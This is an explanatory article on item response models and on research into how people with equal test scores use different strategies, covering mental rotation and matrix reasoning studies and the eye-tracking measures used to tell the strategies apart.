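# Different strategies behind equal test scores, and the item response models built to detect them

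## How tests turn answers into scores, and why equal scores can hide different strategies

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities, knowledge and traits from people's answers to tests. Each question or problem on a test is called an item, and most tests produce a single score, which in the simplest case is the number of items a person got right. Over the past half century, psychometricians have increasingly used item response models, which are formulas for the probability that a given person answers a given item correctly. The big international school surveys, PISA and TIMSS, use these models to report their results, as Chen, Li and colleagues note in *Item Response Theory* (2021). Comparing people by score makes less sense when those with the same score earned it in different ways, as sometimes happens.

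A made-up test of spatial ability has four items. In each, the test taker sees an object and chooses which of four other drawings shows the same object rotated. From item 1 to item 4, the rotation gets larger and fewer details distinguish the drawings. Ana rotates the object in her head, which she finds easy for small rotations but hard for large ones, so she gets items 1 and 2 right and misses items 3 and 4. Ben instead checks the details one by one and loses track when there are many, so he misses items 1 and 2 and gets items 3 and 4 right. Both score two out of four.

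Ana and Ben differ in strategy, the procedure a test-taker uses to get from a question to an answer. The usual definition in cognitive psychology, which the brain-imaging study *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection* repeats, is "a procedure or a set of procedures for achieving a higher level goal". A strategy is narrower than a cognitive style, which is a habitual preference, such as for holistic over analytic thinking. *Sex differences in the strategies of haptic object memory in early adulthood* makes the same distinction. Strategy is also separate from skill, since two people who both turn the object in their heads can differ a great deal in how well they do it.

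### Three models of an answer

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch set out the simplest item response model in a 1960 book and again in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961). In modern notation the Rasch model is

P(correct) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

where θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty lie on one scale, and only the gap between them matters. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a probability of one half. Someone with ability 0.5 who meets an item of difficulty −0.5 has a gap of 1, and since exp(1) is about 2.72, the probability is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73.

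Suppose Ana and Ben's four items have difficulties −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A person of ability 0 has probabilities of 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18 of answering them correctly, which add up to an expected total of 2. The standard estimate of a person's ability θ is the value at which the expected total equals the actual total. Ana and Ben each scored 2, so both have an estimated ability of 0.

Real items differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker test-takers. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the probability rises as ability passes the item's difficulty:

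P(correct) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

Now it matters which items a person got right, because an item with a discrimination of 2 counts twice as much towards the ability estimate as an item with a discrimination of 1. If items 3 and 4 have discrimination 2 and the other two have discrimination 1, Ana's estimate is about −0.1 and Ben's is about 1.1. The model therefore distinguishes the two, but it treats their difference in method as a difference in ability and rates Ben higher.

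How much more able depends on who else took the test, since the discriminations come from everybody's answers. Stemler and Naples (2021), in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, put one simulated person's fixed answers into eight data sets that shared the same item difficulties but differed in discrimination. The person's Rasch estimate hardly moved, while the two-parameter estimate moved substantially. (The two-parameter model is also the one that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted to the test results of 102 language models.)

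The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

With four options, c might be 0.25. A person of ability 0 facing item 4 (difficulty 1.5, discrimination 1) then has a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or 0.39, compared with 0.18 under the Rasch model. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model, and also setting every item's discrimination to 1 gives the Rasch model. Defenders of the Rasch model object that guessing is a behavior of people rather than a property of items, a reply that Stemler and Naples trace to the psychometrician Benjamin Wright. They have a point, because some test-takers guess and others don't, yet c belongs to the item and is the same for everyone.

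### Local independence

All three models assume local independence, which means that among people of the same ability, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another. The probability of a whole pattern of answers is then the product of the probabilities of its individual answers. At ability 0, Ana's pattern has a probability of 0.82 × 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.82, or about 0.26, where the last two factors are her chances of missing items 3 and 4. Ben's pattern has a probability of about 0.005 at the same ability.

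Rasch pointed out that answers still correlate across a population, because people differ in ability. Suppose half of all test-takers have ability 1, half have ability −1, and everyone answers two items of difficulty 0. Within each half, the answers are independent. In the whole population, 50 percent get each item right and 30 percent get both right, compared with the 25 percent expected if the answers were independent.

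The assumption fails when something besides ability affects several answers at once. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) gives the example of a student's health or mood on the day of the test. A student's strategy could also make the assumption fail, since it too affects many answers.

### What the Rasch model assumes about strategy

Ana's pattern is about 55 times as probable as Ben's at every ability. Each of them has two right answers, so θ enters both products in the same way and cancels in the ratio, which leaves only the item difficulties and equals exp(4), or about 55. For any two patterns with the same total, the ratio likewise doesn't depend on ability. Once the total is known, which items a person got right adds no information about that person's ability. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic, and this property is what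 the Rasch model's admirers value most. Rasch wanted a comparison between two people to come out the same whichever items the tester used, and the model achieves this without any assumption about how ability is distributed in the population.

However, b has no subscript for the person, so items 1 to 4 have the same order of difficulty, with the same gaps between them, for everyone who takes the test. Rost (1990), in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes*, calls this a strong requirement and notes that a researcher may want items whose difficulty varies between groups, because such items can indicate alternative strategies. The requirement is reasonable if everyone works in the same way. In that case, according to Mislevy and Verhelst (1987) in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, θ measures how well a person carries out the shared strategy, and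 b reflects how many operations the item demands and how complex they are.

Under this assumption, Ben is an anomaly. The Rasch model predicts that, of all people who score two on the four items, 59 percent will have Ana's pattern and 1 percent will have Ben's. Analysts can detect such cases with fit statistics, which measure how far a person's answers depart from the expected order. Stemler and Naples suggest examining a badly fitting person's answers for things like cheating, and leaving the person out of further analyses if necessary. If many people fit badly, they advise asking whether the scale works for that population, but analysts would probably treat a single case like Ben's as noise.

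The total score is still useful. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, defend it because people with higher totals tend to have higher ability under a wide range of item response models. Mislevy (2025), replying in *Are Sum Scores a Great Accomplishment of Psychometrics or Intuitive Test Theory?*, accepts the mathematics and values it partly because it helps identify cases where the pattern a researcher cares about does not show up in the total. Differences in strategy seem to be one of those cases, because the ordering result holds if one of these models is right for the people tested, and a second strategy puts that in doubt.

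### One item, two routes

Mislevy and Verhelst illustrate the problem with a hypothetical three-item test. For each item, the test-taker decides whether a drawing could show a given object after it has been rotated. One strategy is to rotate the object mentally, which is harder for larger angles. Another is to compare features without rotating anything, which is harder when there are more features. Each strategy follows a Rasch model with its own item difficulties. The probabilities below are for a person whose proficiency at the strategy in use is 0.

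| Item | Angle | Features to match | Difficulty by turning | P(correct) by turning | Difficulty by comparing | P(correct) by comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3 | −1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 120° | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | −1 | 0.73 |

Item 1 is the easiest item for people who turn the object and the hardest for people who compare features, so no single value of b can describe its difficulty for both groups. An analyst who fits one Rasch model to a mixed group will get a compromise value that is wrong for both.

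Local independence also fails. Suppose half the group turns and half compares, and everyone has proficiency 0. Then 43 percent get item 1 right and 50 percent get item 3 right. If the answers were independent, 21 percent would get both right, but only 14 percent do, because people who find one of these items easy find the other hard. Models that try to recover strategies from answers use this leftover dependence. Some sort test-takers into unobserved groups (latent classes), some also give each group its own item difficulties (mixture models), and others replace the single ability with a list of separate skills (attributes).

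The two columns of difficulties run in opposite directions, which makes the strategies much easier to tell apart from the answers. If comparing features made the same items hard by the same amounts as the other strategy does, one Rasch model would fit everybody, and the answers would not reveal the second strategy.

Crossed difficulties can arise without different strategies. Rost analysed 869 adults' answers to ten physics items and found two groups of middling performers. One group found the first five items easier, and the other found the last five easier. The first five asked for theoretical knowledge, such as why a perpetual motion machine would not work, and the last five for practical knowledge, such as how to draw a circuit for two lamps. Rost read the groups as theoretically and practically oriented people. They may have known different things but approached the items in much the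 same way.

### Three questions to keep apart

Equal test scores don't show whether people in a population use different strategies. Mislevy and Verhelst describe a study by K. S. Macrae of adults who took Raven's matrices, a test in which one finds the missing piece of a pattern of figures. Total scores did not differ significantly between groups of different age and educational background. But when people described how they had solved the items, those with an academic background were much more likely to report an "algorithmic" strategy, and those with a vocational background a "holistic" one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the groups' scores were equal, and Mislevy and Verhelst caution that introspective reports may be unreliable.

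People doing arithmetic change strategy between problems, choosing afresh on each one, according to the behavioural research that *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection* reviews. *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic* examines children who switch partway through a single problem. Evidence that people differ from one another cannot show whether any one person switches. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that a measurement model of differences between people does not apply to the individual person. So an analysis that divides test-takers into "turners" and "comparers" does not show that any one of them used a single strategy throughout.

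Mislevy and Verhelst assume that each person uses one strategy throughout the test, and they admit that this assumption is undesirable for many important problems. They suggest adding a group for people who use whichever strategy suits each item. In the three-item test, the difficulties for this group would be −1, 0 and −1, with the middle item hardest. That pattern would in principle distinguish them from the other two groups, but the model would have to identify a third group from the same data.

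Right and wrong answers alone can sometimes show either of these things, but only weakly when the test is short. Mislevy and Verhelst calculate an example in which three quarters of the population turn the object and one quarter compare features. If a person misses item 1 of the three but gets items 2 and 3 right, the probability that they compared features rises from 0.25 to 0.72. That is a big shift from three answers, but it still leaves a 28 percent chance that the person turned the object. The calculation also assumes the item difficulties under each strategy and the share of people using it, which a researcher would normally have to estimate or defend.

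In their second, more discouraging example, Mislevy and Verhelst simulated answers to four items from 1,200 people, 1,000 of whom followed a Rasch model while the other 200 guessed at random. An ordinary Rasch model, with no allowance for guessers, fitted the data acceptably (a chi-square of 7.16 on 8 degrees of freedom, where chance alone would produce a value near 8). The usual check therefore failed to reveal that one person in six was guessing. Mislevy and Verhelst thought that fifty items would be enough, provided some were very hard for the people following the Rasch model. Failing that, they recommended also recording response times, eye movements, and which wrong option a person picked.

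Adding more items of the usual kind may not help much in identifying test takers' strategies. Mislevy and Verhelst point out that test developers build most tests to keep differences between strategies small, since such differences make the total score less reliable. Developers therefore have good reason to discard items that are easy with one strategy and hard with another, even though these items are the most informative for detecting strategies.

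## Mental rotation: turning the whole figure, turning parts, or comparing features

People do use both strategies from the made-up rotation tests, turning and comparing. The standard task for studying them comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), by Shepard and Metzler. Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into a rigid arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two drawings showed the same object in orientations that differed by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and made errors on only 3.2 percent of the pairs.

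When the objects were the same, responses took about 1 second on average at 0 degrees and 4 to 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Response time rose in a nearly straight line between those angles for every participant. Shepard and Metzler suggested that people rotate a mental image at a steady speed, about 60 degrees per second for these objects, and the participants described doing so. Later researchers took the straight line as the sign of mental rotation. They attributed its slope (the extra time per degree) to the rotation itself, and its intercept (the time at 0 degrees) to taking in the figures and choosing a response.

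However, the line doesn't show whether people rotate the whole object. In interviews afterwards, Shepard and Metzler's participants described what sounds more like turning parts. They typically said they tried to turn one end of an object to match the corresponding end of the other, and called the pair different if the free ends then failed to match.

### What each strategy predicts

*Individual Differences in Mental Rotation* (Khooshabeh, Hegarty and Shipley, 2013) distinguishes three strategies. In holistic rotation, a person pictures one figure, turns the whole image until it lines up with the other figure, and checks whether the two match. In piecemeal rotation, the person turns one part, such as an end arm, until it matches its counterpart, then applies the same turn to the other parts and checks each of them. In analytic feature comparison, the person looks for a relation between parts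 that stays the same from every angle, such as the two end arms being parallel, and checks, without turning either figure, whether the other has it too.

| Strategy | Response time | Errors | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic rotation | Rises with angle, whatever the number of parts | More at large angles, and on figures that are hard to picture as a whole | About one look at each figure before switching to the other |
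| Piecemeal rotation | Rises with angle, more steeply when there are more parts | More at large angles, where people lose track of the parts already turned | Several looks at parts of a figure before switching |
| Feature comparison | Does not depend on angle | Mostly on mirror images, at any angle | Looks at the telling parts, with no more looks at large angles |

An object and its mirror image are hard to tell apart by comparing features, because if the end arms are parallel in one, they are also parallel in the other. Shepard and Metzler used mirror images so that participants couldn't rely on a distinctive feature instead of rotating the object.

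Response times rise with angle whether people rotate the whole figure or rotate it part by part, so researchers who want to tell these strategies apart also have to vary the figures. Early experiments that did so gave conflicting results. According to Khooshabeh and colleagues, Lynn Cooper found in 1975 that flat shapes with more corners took no longer to rotate, which suggests that people rotated them whole, but others found that complexity slowed people down on harder tasks.

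### Removing cubes from the figures

Khooshabeh and colleagues removed cubes from the figures on half the trials. They reasoned that a fragmented figure is very difficult to rotate as a whole, but that missing cubes should make no difference to someone who rotates it part by part.

In their first experiment, 38 students judged 100 pairs of complete figures and 100 fragmented pairs, in which one figure had cubes missing. The researchers ranked the students by accuracy on the 50 complete pairs whose correct answer was "same". The 14 "good imagers" averaged 47 correct and the 13 "poor imagers" averaged 34, while guessing would average 25. In the second experiment, with 57 students, both figures in the fragmented pairs had cubes missing, and the researchers compared 20 good imagers with 19 poor ones. The results below are for "same" pairs.

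| Measure | Good imagers, complete | Good imagers, fragmented | Poor imagers, complete | Poor imagers, fragmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: mean time | 3.26 s | 4.60 s | 4.12 s | 4.44 s |
| Experiment 1: slope per degree | 20 ms | 28 ms | 24 ms | 20 ms |
| Experiment 2: mean time | 4.02 s | 5.22 s | 3.44 s | 3.39 s |
| Experiment 2: slope per degree, 0–80° | 25 ms | 45 ms | 27 ms | 25 ms |
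| Experiment 2: mean correct out of 5 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 3.43 | 3.40 |

Missing cubes slowed the good imagers by more than a second in both experiments but did not significantly change the poor imagers' times. Khooshabeh and colleagues concluded that good imagers normally rotate whole figures and switch strategy when they have to, whereas poor imagers rotate part by part throughout. They also considered whether good imagers might mentally fill in the missing cubes and then rotate the whole figure. Filling in would add the same amount of time at every angle without changing the slope, so the steeper slope in the first experiment is evidence against it.

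The second experiment gave less clear results. Over the full range of angles, slopes were shallower for fragmented figures, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They then analyzed the two halves of the range separately. Up to 80 degrees, good imagers had a much steeper slope on fragmented figures, but from 100 degrees on, their response times no longer rose with angle. The researchers suggest that good imagers rotated parts at small angles and compared features at large ones. Because they split the range only after seeing the data, this is more a hypothesis than a finding. Good imagers' intercept also rose from 2.2 to 3.8 seconds, as expected if they were filling in the figures, although Khooshabeh and colleagues attribute the rise to the time needed to choose a strategy.

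The flattening itself may well be real. Eich, Tomshe and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Strategies in the Mental Rotation Task Revealed by Eye Tracking*, found that students' response times rose between 20 and 60 degrees and levelled off between 120 and 160. But if people stop rotating at large angles, they need a feature that distinguishes an object from its mirror image, and parallel arms don't. They might note which way each bend goes relative to the arms before it, but that takes much more work.

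A bigger limitation for the question of equal scores is that Khooshabeh and colleagues grouped participants by accuracy on the rotation task itself, so the people they compared had very different scores. They also did not ask participants how they had solved the problems. By their own account, the data show at most that good imagers work more holistically than poor ones.

### Five classes on the paper test

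Psychologists who measure spatial ability mostly use a paper version of the task, the Mental Rotations Test, which Steven Vandenberg and Allan Kuse published in 1978. Each item shows a target and four other figures, and the test-taker has to find the two that depict the same object as the target. In some items the wrong options are mirror images of the target. In others they are differently built objects, which a test-taker can rule out by comparing features. The test therefore happens to include items that could distinguish between strategies.

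Geiser, Lehmann and Eid (2006) used this property when they applied latent class analysis to the answers that 1,695 German pupils and students gave to 24 items. They found five unobserved groups. Three differed mainly in how many items their members had reached before time ran out. The fourth did very badly throughout. The fifth did well on the items with differently built wrong options and poorly on the rest. Geiser and colleagues interpreted its members as comparing features and called them "nonrotators".

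An analyst who assumed that each class was a strategy would have counted five strategies where the data suggest perhaps two, because working speed produced most of the classes. There is better evidence that the nonrotators are a strategy class, since the items they solved are the ones that feature comparison should solve, as predicted from the items' content. Even so, someone who rotates figures clumsily might also find it easier to reject a differently built object than a mirror image, and would give much the same answers.

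Geiser and Janssen (2010), in *On the relationship between solution strategies in two mental rotation tasks*, checked whether people fall into the same class on different tests. They gave 346 German students the Mental Rotations Test and a test in which people compare cubes with patterned faces. Students classed as analytic on one test tended to be classed as analytic on the other, so the class is unlikely to be specific to one set of items. But the researchers inferred the strategy from the answers on both tests, and students who rotate poorly on one would presumably do so on the other, which could produce the same result.

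### What test-takers say they do

In the first of two studies in *Ability and sex differences in spatial thinking* (Hegarty, 2017), 47 students thought aloud while solving ten items of the Mental Rotations Test and then described what they had done. Hegarty coded five strategies. Students mentally rotated the figures on 76 percent of trials, described the direction of each arm in turn on 49 percent, counted cubes on 37 percent, and imagined looking from another position on 9 percent. On 19 percent they used what Hegarty calls the global-shape strategy, ruling out options by checking, for example, whether the end arms were parallel.

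These percentages add up to well over 100 because students used an average of 1.87 strategies per trial. This is a problem for models like Mislevy and Verhelst's, which allow each person only one strategy.

Rotating the figures was not significantly related to students' scores, probably because nearly all of them did it. Students who reported using global shape tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.37). In the second study, 50 chemistry students took the test under normal time limits and then ranked the strategies they had used. Those who put holistic rotation among their top three tended to score higher (0.38), and those who counted the cubes in every arm tended to score lower (−0.48). Piecemeal rotation was almost unrelated to scores (0.05). The correlation for global shape was weaker than in the first study, at 0.25, and was not significant.

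Hegarty therefore argues that the test does not measure spatial imagery alone. Some successful test-takers seem to have the memory capacity to rotate complex images, while others do well by finding shortcuts. This comes closer than the missing-cubes experiments to showing that people with equal scores use different strategies, although Hegarty did not match people by score and then compare their strategies.

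The results also challenge the usual reading of the nonrotator class. Geiser and colleagues saw feature comparison as a fallback for people who could not rotate, yet some of Hegarty's highest scorers relied on it. Women were overrepresented in the nonrotator class, whereas in Hegarty's first study 11 of 24 men and only 2 of 23 women reported using global shape. Both results make sense if the class contains only people who compare features and have few other strategies. Someone who compares features when that works and otherwise rotates will get both kinds of item right, and latent class analysis will group that person with the good rotators.

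Use of the shortcut can also be hard to detect from the pattern of answers. Hegarty's students did only slightly better on items with differently built options than on items with mirror images, and the difference was not significant in either study. One reason Hegarty suggests is that people who solve some items quickly by global shape have more time for the others, so they also do better on items where the strategy is useless. The best evidence that the strategy helps comes from an experiment in which Boone and Hegarty taught it to participants. On tasks with differently built objects, the participants' performance improved and the usual advantage of men over women was no longer evident.

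### Labels and eye movements

Nazareth, Killick and colleagues (2019) found in *Strategy Selection versus Flexibility* that people asked for verbal reports often couldn't explain how they had decided, and gave answers like "I just knew." This is one reason researchers have turned to eye movements, but they don't agree on what to call the strategies they are looking for.

Nazareth and colleagues list several competing pairs of terms for strategies, including holistic and piecemeal, imagery and analytic, and flipping and spinning. Saunders and Quaiser-Pohl (2021), in *Identifying solution strategies in a mental-rotation test with gender-stereotyped objects*, treat piecemeal strategies as analytic, whereas Khooshabeh and colleagues count them as a form of rotation. The definition affects how one interprets response times. Eich and colleagues call a strategy "piecemeal" when times level off at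 large angles, because people compare parts. For Khooshabeh and colleagues, a piecemeal strategy makes times rise more steeply, and levelling off is a sign that people have stopped rotating.

One common gaze measure divides the number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) within a figure by the number of switches between figures. A value near 1 is supposed to indicate holistic rotation, and a higher value piecemeal rotation. Khooshabeh and Hegarty found values near 1 among people with high spatial ability and higher values among those with low ability. When Nazareth and colleagues applied the measure to 145 students who each judged 40 pairs of figures, men averaged 2.35 and women 2.58, so by this measure both averages indicated piecemeal rotation. The ratio had almost no correlation with the students' scores (−0.04).

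Nazareth and colleagues then grouped the same students by four eye-movement measures together, including how many times they fixated and how long they looked. One group made few fixations and switches and the other made many, which the researchers interpreted as holistic and piecemeal rotation. The piecemeal group averaged 34.7 correct out of 40 and the holistic group 27.4, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted from earlier work. Piecemeal rotation may have worked better for these students, but frequent switching could also be a sign of careful checking, whichever way a person rotates.

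Saunders and Quaiser-Pohl point out that even the raw counts depend on the equipment and software, because different recording rates and different algorithms for converting eye positions into fixations produce different results. A cutoff of exactly 1 therefore seems unreliable. They also object that most studies look only for two strategies chosen in advance. In their own more open-ended study, they had 26 people compare pictures of a wrench and a brush, and found four gaze patterns. The most common pattern depended on the object, so the patterns may partly reflect where an object's distinctive features are.

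*Investigating Cognitive Strategies in a Mental Rotation Task* (Khanikar, 2025) compared maps of where people looked with their descriptions of how they had solved each item. The two agreed for 8 of 10 holistic and 7 of 9 piecemeal solutions. However, these solutions came from only four people, and Khanikar derived the rules for classifying the maps from the same data.

A stronger check is to tell people which strategy to use and see whether their eye movements change. In *Inducing strategies to solve a mental rotation task is possible*, Fernández Méndez, Cepero Amores and colleagues (2024) let participants solve the first block of problems however they liked. For the second block, they told 42 people to rotate the whole object and 43 to rotate it part by part. Both groups performed better in the second block, possibly because of practice. But fixations and eye movements became less frequent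 in the holistic group and more frequent in the piecemeal group, and practice alone would not explain changes in opposite directions.

The number of fixations therefore changes with strategy, at least when people follow instructions. Inferring the strategy of someone who has had no instructions is harder, because comparing features, combining strategies or double-checking an answer can also change the number of fixations.

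## Matrix reasoning: building the answer first or eliminating the options

Raven's matrices, the test in Macrae's study of people with academic and vocational backgrounds, are puzzles made of abstract figures. Most research on how people solve them uses the Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which each item is a 3 × 3 grid with the bottom right cell empty. The test-taker works out how the figures change along the rows or columns, then picks the missing figure from eight options below the grid. The main set has 36 items, which get harder as the test goes on. Researchers often use the score as their only measure of general intelligence.

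People solve matrix reasoning items in two main ways. In constructive matching, a person infers the rules from the grid and builds the missing figure mentally before looking for it among the options. In response elimination, the person compares the options with the grid and discards those that don't fit until one is left.

### One item solved twice

In this invented item, every cell contains a shape with dots inside it and bars around it.

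| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Circle, 1 dot, bar above | Square, 2 dots, bar below | Triangle, 3 dots, bars above and below |
| Middle row | Square, 1 dot, bars above and left | Triangle, 2 dots, bar on the left | Circle, 3 dots, bar above |
| Bottom row | Triangle, 1 dot, bars left and below | Circle, 2 dots, bars above and below | ? |

The matrix follows three rules. The number of dots rises from one to three along each row, and each row has one circle, one square and one triangle. The third rule, which is harder to spot, is that the right-hand cell has only the bars that appear in exactly one of the other two cells in its row. Someone using constructive matching finds all three rules, pictures a square with three dots and bars above and on the left, and looks for it among the options.

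Someone using elimination starts from the options and notices that they have different numbers of dots. Both cells above the gap have three dots, so the person rules out the five options with one or two. The other three options are a circle, a triangle and a square. The bottom row already has a triangle and a circle, so the person picks the square, which is correct, without having to think about the bars. If the options had included a second square with three dots but different bars, the person would have had to guess between the two.

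Researchers disagree about what to call this. Jarosz, Raden and Wiley (2019) described a hybrid strategy, "isolate-and-eliminate", in which people work out one rule, discard the options that break it, and repeat. *Exploring Critical Eye-Tracking Metrics for Identifying Cognitive Strategies* (2025) defines ordinary elimination in nearly the same way, as discarding options based on some of the rules. Von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, restricts elimination to people who don't construct any part of the answer. By that definition, the person in the example would be using the hybrid strategy.

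### Where people look, and for how long

Constructive matching and elimination should produce different eye movements. A person who builds the answer first should spend most of the time on the grid, look at the options late, and rarely switch between the two. A person who eliminates options should look at them early and switch often. Researchers therefore measure the share of time spent on the grid, the time before the first look at the options, and the number of switches. They usually divide this number by the time spent on the item, because slower people have more time to switch.

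Bethell-Fox, Lohman and Snow (1984) recorded the eye movements of 28 people solving geometric analogies (A is to B as C is to what?). *Eye Movements and Cognitive Strategy in a Fluid Intelligence Test* (Laurence, Mecca and colleagues, 2018) reports that the recordings distinguished the two strategies, as far as the eye trackers of the time allowed, and suggested that constructive matching, or building the answer first, worked better. Vigneau, Caissie and Bors (2006) found the same pattern in 55 people solving Raven's matrices. Higher scorers spent a larger share of their time on the grid and switched less often between it and the answer options, although they took no longer overall.

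Laurence and colleagues tested 34 students on a different matrix test, and the rate of switching alone explained 45 percent of the variance in their scores. In *Looking with the (computer) mouse*, Rivollier, Quinton and colleagues (2020) used a computer mouse instead of an eye tracker. Their 130 participants moved the mouse to switch between seeing the grid and seeing the options, and could see only one at a time. The table shows how each measure correlated with test scores.

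| Study | People | Switches per second | Share of time on the grid | Time before first look at options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigneau and colleagues | 55 | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Laurence and colleagues | 34 | −0.68 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Rivollier and colleagues | 130 | −0.55 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| von Gugelberg | 300 | −0.44 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

These correlations don't show that constructive matching causes higher scores, since it may be that only able people can manage it. But they suggest that people with equal scores often work differently. If switching and scores correlate at −0.5, three quarters of the variation in switching is unrelated to the score. Little of that seems to be measurement error, because people who switch often on some items also do so on others. Von Gugelberg and Troche (2025), in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*,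 estimated the reliability of the switching rate at 0.97, where 1 would mean no error. However, Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, warn that single gaze measures are often much less reliable.

All these measures ignore most of the order in which people look at things. In 2011, Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg introduced a method that uses the sequence of eye movements between parts of an item. They used it to study practice in *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?* (2015), in which 35 people took Raven's matrices twice. Changes in strategy, as inferred from the gaze sequences, accounted for a third of the variance in how much people's scores improved. After the researchers removed this part, the remaining improvement was no longer significant. With only 35 people, however, the study could easily have missed a real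 improvement in reasoning.

Where test-takers look depends on the matrix itself as well as on their strategy. De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2023), in *Responses to Raven matrices*, found that 159 engineering students looked more often at the central cell and at visually complex cells. This is mainly a problem for comparing items, since everyone who takes the test sees the same figures. Pure cases of either strategy are also hard to find. *Taking another look at intelligence and personality using an eye-tracking approach* describes a plan to pick out clear examples by hand and use them to classify everyone else, which was abandoned because there were too few, possibly because the test was timed.

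### A Rasch model with eye movements

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) combined eye movements and answers in a single model, which *Exploring Critical Eye-Tracking Metrics for Identifying Cognitive Strategies* sets out in detail. For someone who eliminates, it is the ordinary Rasch model, with ability θ and item difficulty b. Constructive matching adds a gain, e, which differs between items but is never negative:

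P(correct by matching) = exp(θ − b + e) / (1 + exp(θ − b + e))

The model doesn't assume that anyone's strategy is known. It estimates the probability, m, that a given person used constructive matching on a given item, and weights the two formulas accordingly:

P(correct) = m × P(correct by matching) + (1 − m) × P(correct by elimination)

The value of m comes from three gaze measures: the share of time on the grid, the switching rate, and the share of time before the first look at the options. The model multiplies each measure by a weight, adds the results to get s, and sets m = exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)). Suppose a person's ability equals the item's difficulty and the gain is 1. The person then has a 0.50 probability of succeeding by elimination and a 0.73 probability by matching. If m is 0.8, the overall probability is 0.68.

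Mislevy and Verhelst assumed that each person keeps to one strategy, whereas this model lets the strategy vary from item to item. Liu and colleagues found that the two time measures helped predict strategy but the switching rate did not, although it had been the best predictor of scores in the study by Laurence and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also found that high-ability participants used more constructive matching on difficult items, while low-ability participants used less.

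Because e can't be negative, elimination can never work better than matching in the model for people of equal ability. Yet in the invented item, someone who can't work out the bar rule will do better by eliminating. The same restriction means that whichever way of looking goes with more right answers gets the name "constructive matching", so the model can't provide independent evidence that matching is the better strategy.

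Difficulty raises a similar problem. Liu and colleagues standardized the gaze measures separately for each item, and the formula for s has no constant term. A person with average eye movements therefore has an m of exactly 0.5 on every item, easy or hard. Liu and colleagues reported that difficulty alone did not predict constructive matching, but their model could hardly have shown the whole group changing strategy as items got harder.

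They also counted people as using the hybrid strategy on an item when m did not differ significantly from 0.5. This might mean that someone mixed the two strategies, or only that the data were too weak to show which one the person used. *Exploring Critical Eye-Tracking Metrics* doesn't help to validate the classifications either. It found that, of seven measures, the share of time on the grid best predicted the strategies assigned by the model, but the model had used that measure to assign them.

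### Strategy and the position of an item

Reasoning ability doesn't fully explain the pattern of right and wrong answers on Raven's matrices. Models fit better when they include a second difference between people that has more influence on each successive item. Psychologists call this the item-position effect. A leading explanation is that the same rules recur, and some people learn them faster than others during the test.

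Von Gugelberg and Troche asked whether the effect is related to changes in strategy. They gave people all 36 items with a 30-minute limit and obtained complete eye-movement data from 210. Their main analysis covers the 164 who finished. They separated each person's usual way of looking from how it changed over the test. Reasoning ability was strongly related to people's usual switching rate (−0.67), share of time on the grid (0.59), and share of time before the first look at the options (0.61), but not significantly related to changes in these measures.

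The item-position effect was related to two of the changes. People with a stronger effect came to switch less, which suggests more constructive matching, but also to look at the options sooner, which suggests less of it. Von Gugelberg and Troche think some people may glance at the options early to get an overview before working on the grid. If so, looking early is a poor sign that someone is eliminating options.

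Because Raven's items get steadily harder, this study couldn't separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its difficulty. Von Gugelberg then used another matrix test, in which hard and easy items alternate irregularly, with 300 people (probably including many of the same participants). On harder items, people switched less between the grid and the options and spent a larger share of their time on the grid, but looked at the options sooner. The 2025 study had found the same three trends from the first item to the last, so rising difficulty probably caused them. People also differed more in how their behavior changed over the test than in how they responded to difficulty, which suggests that giving each person a single strategy label would miss a lot.

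### Taking the options away

Removing the answer options prevents people from eliminating them, so several researchers have changed the answer format to see whether the scores become a better measure of reasoning. In *Reducing response elimination strategies enhances the construct validity of figural matrices*, Arendasy and Sommer (2013) first tested 418 people and found that scores were less closely related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, when people used elimination. In a second study, with 1,890 people, they redesigned the wrong options to make elimination harder, and the test became a better measure of the intended ability.

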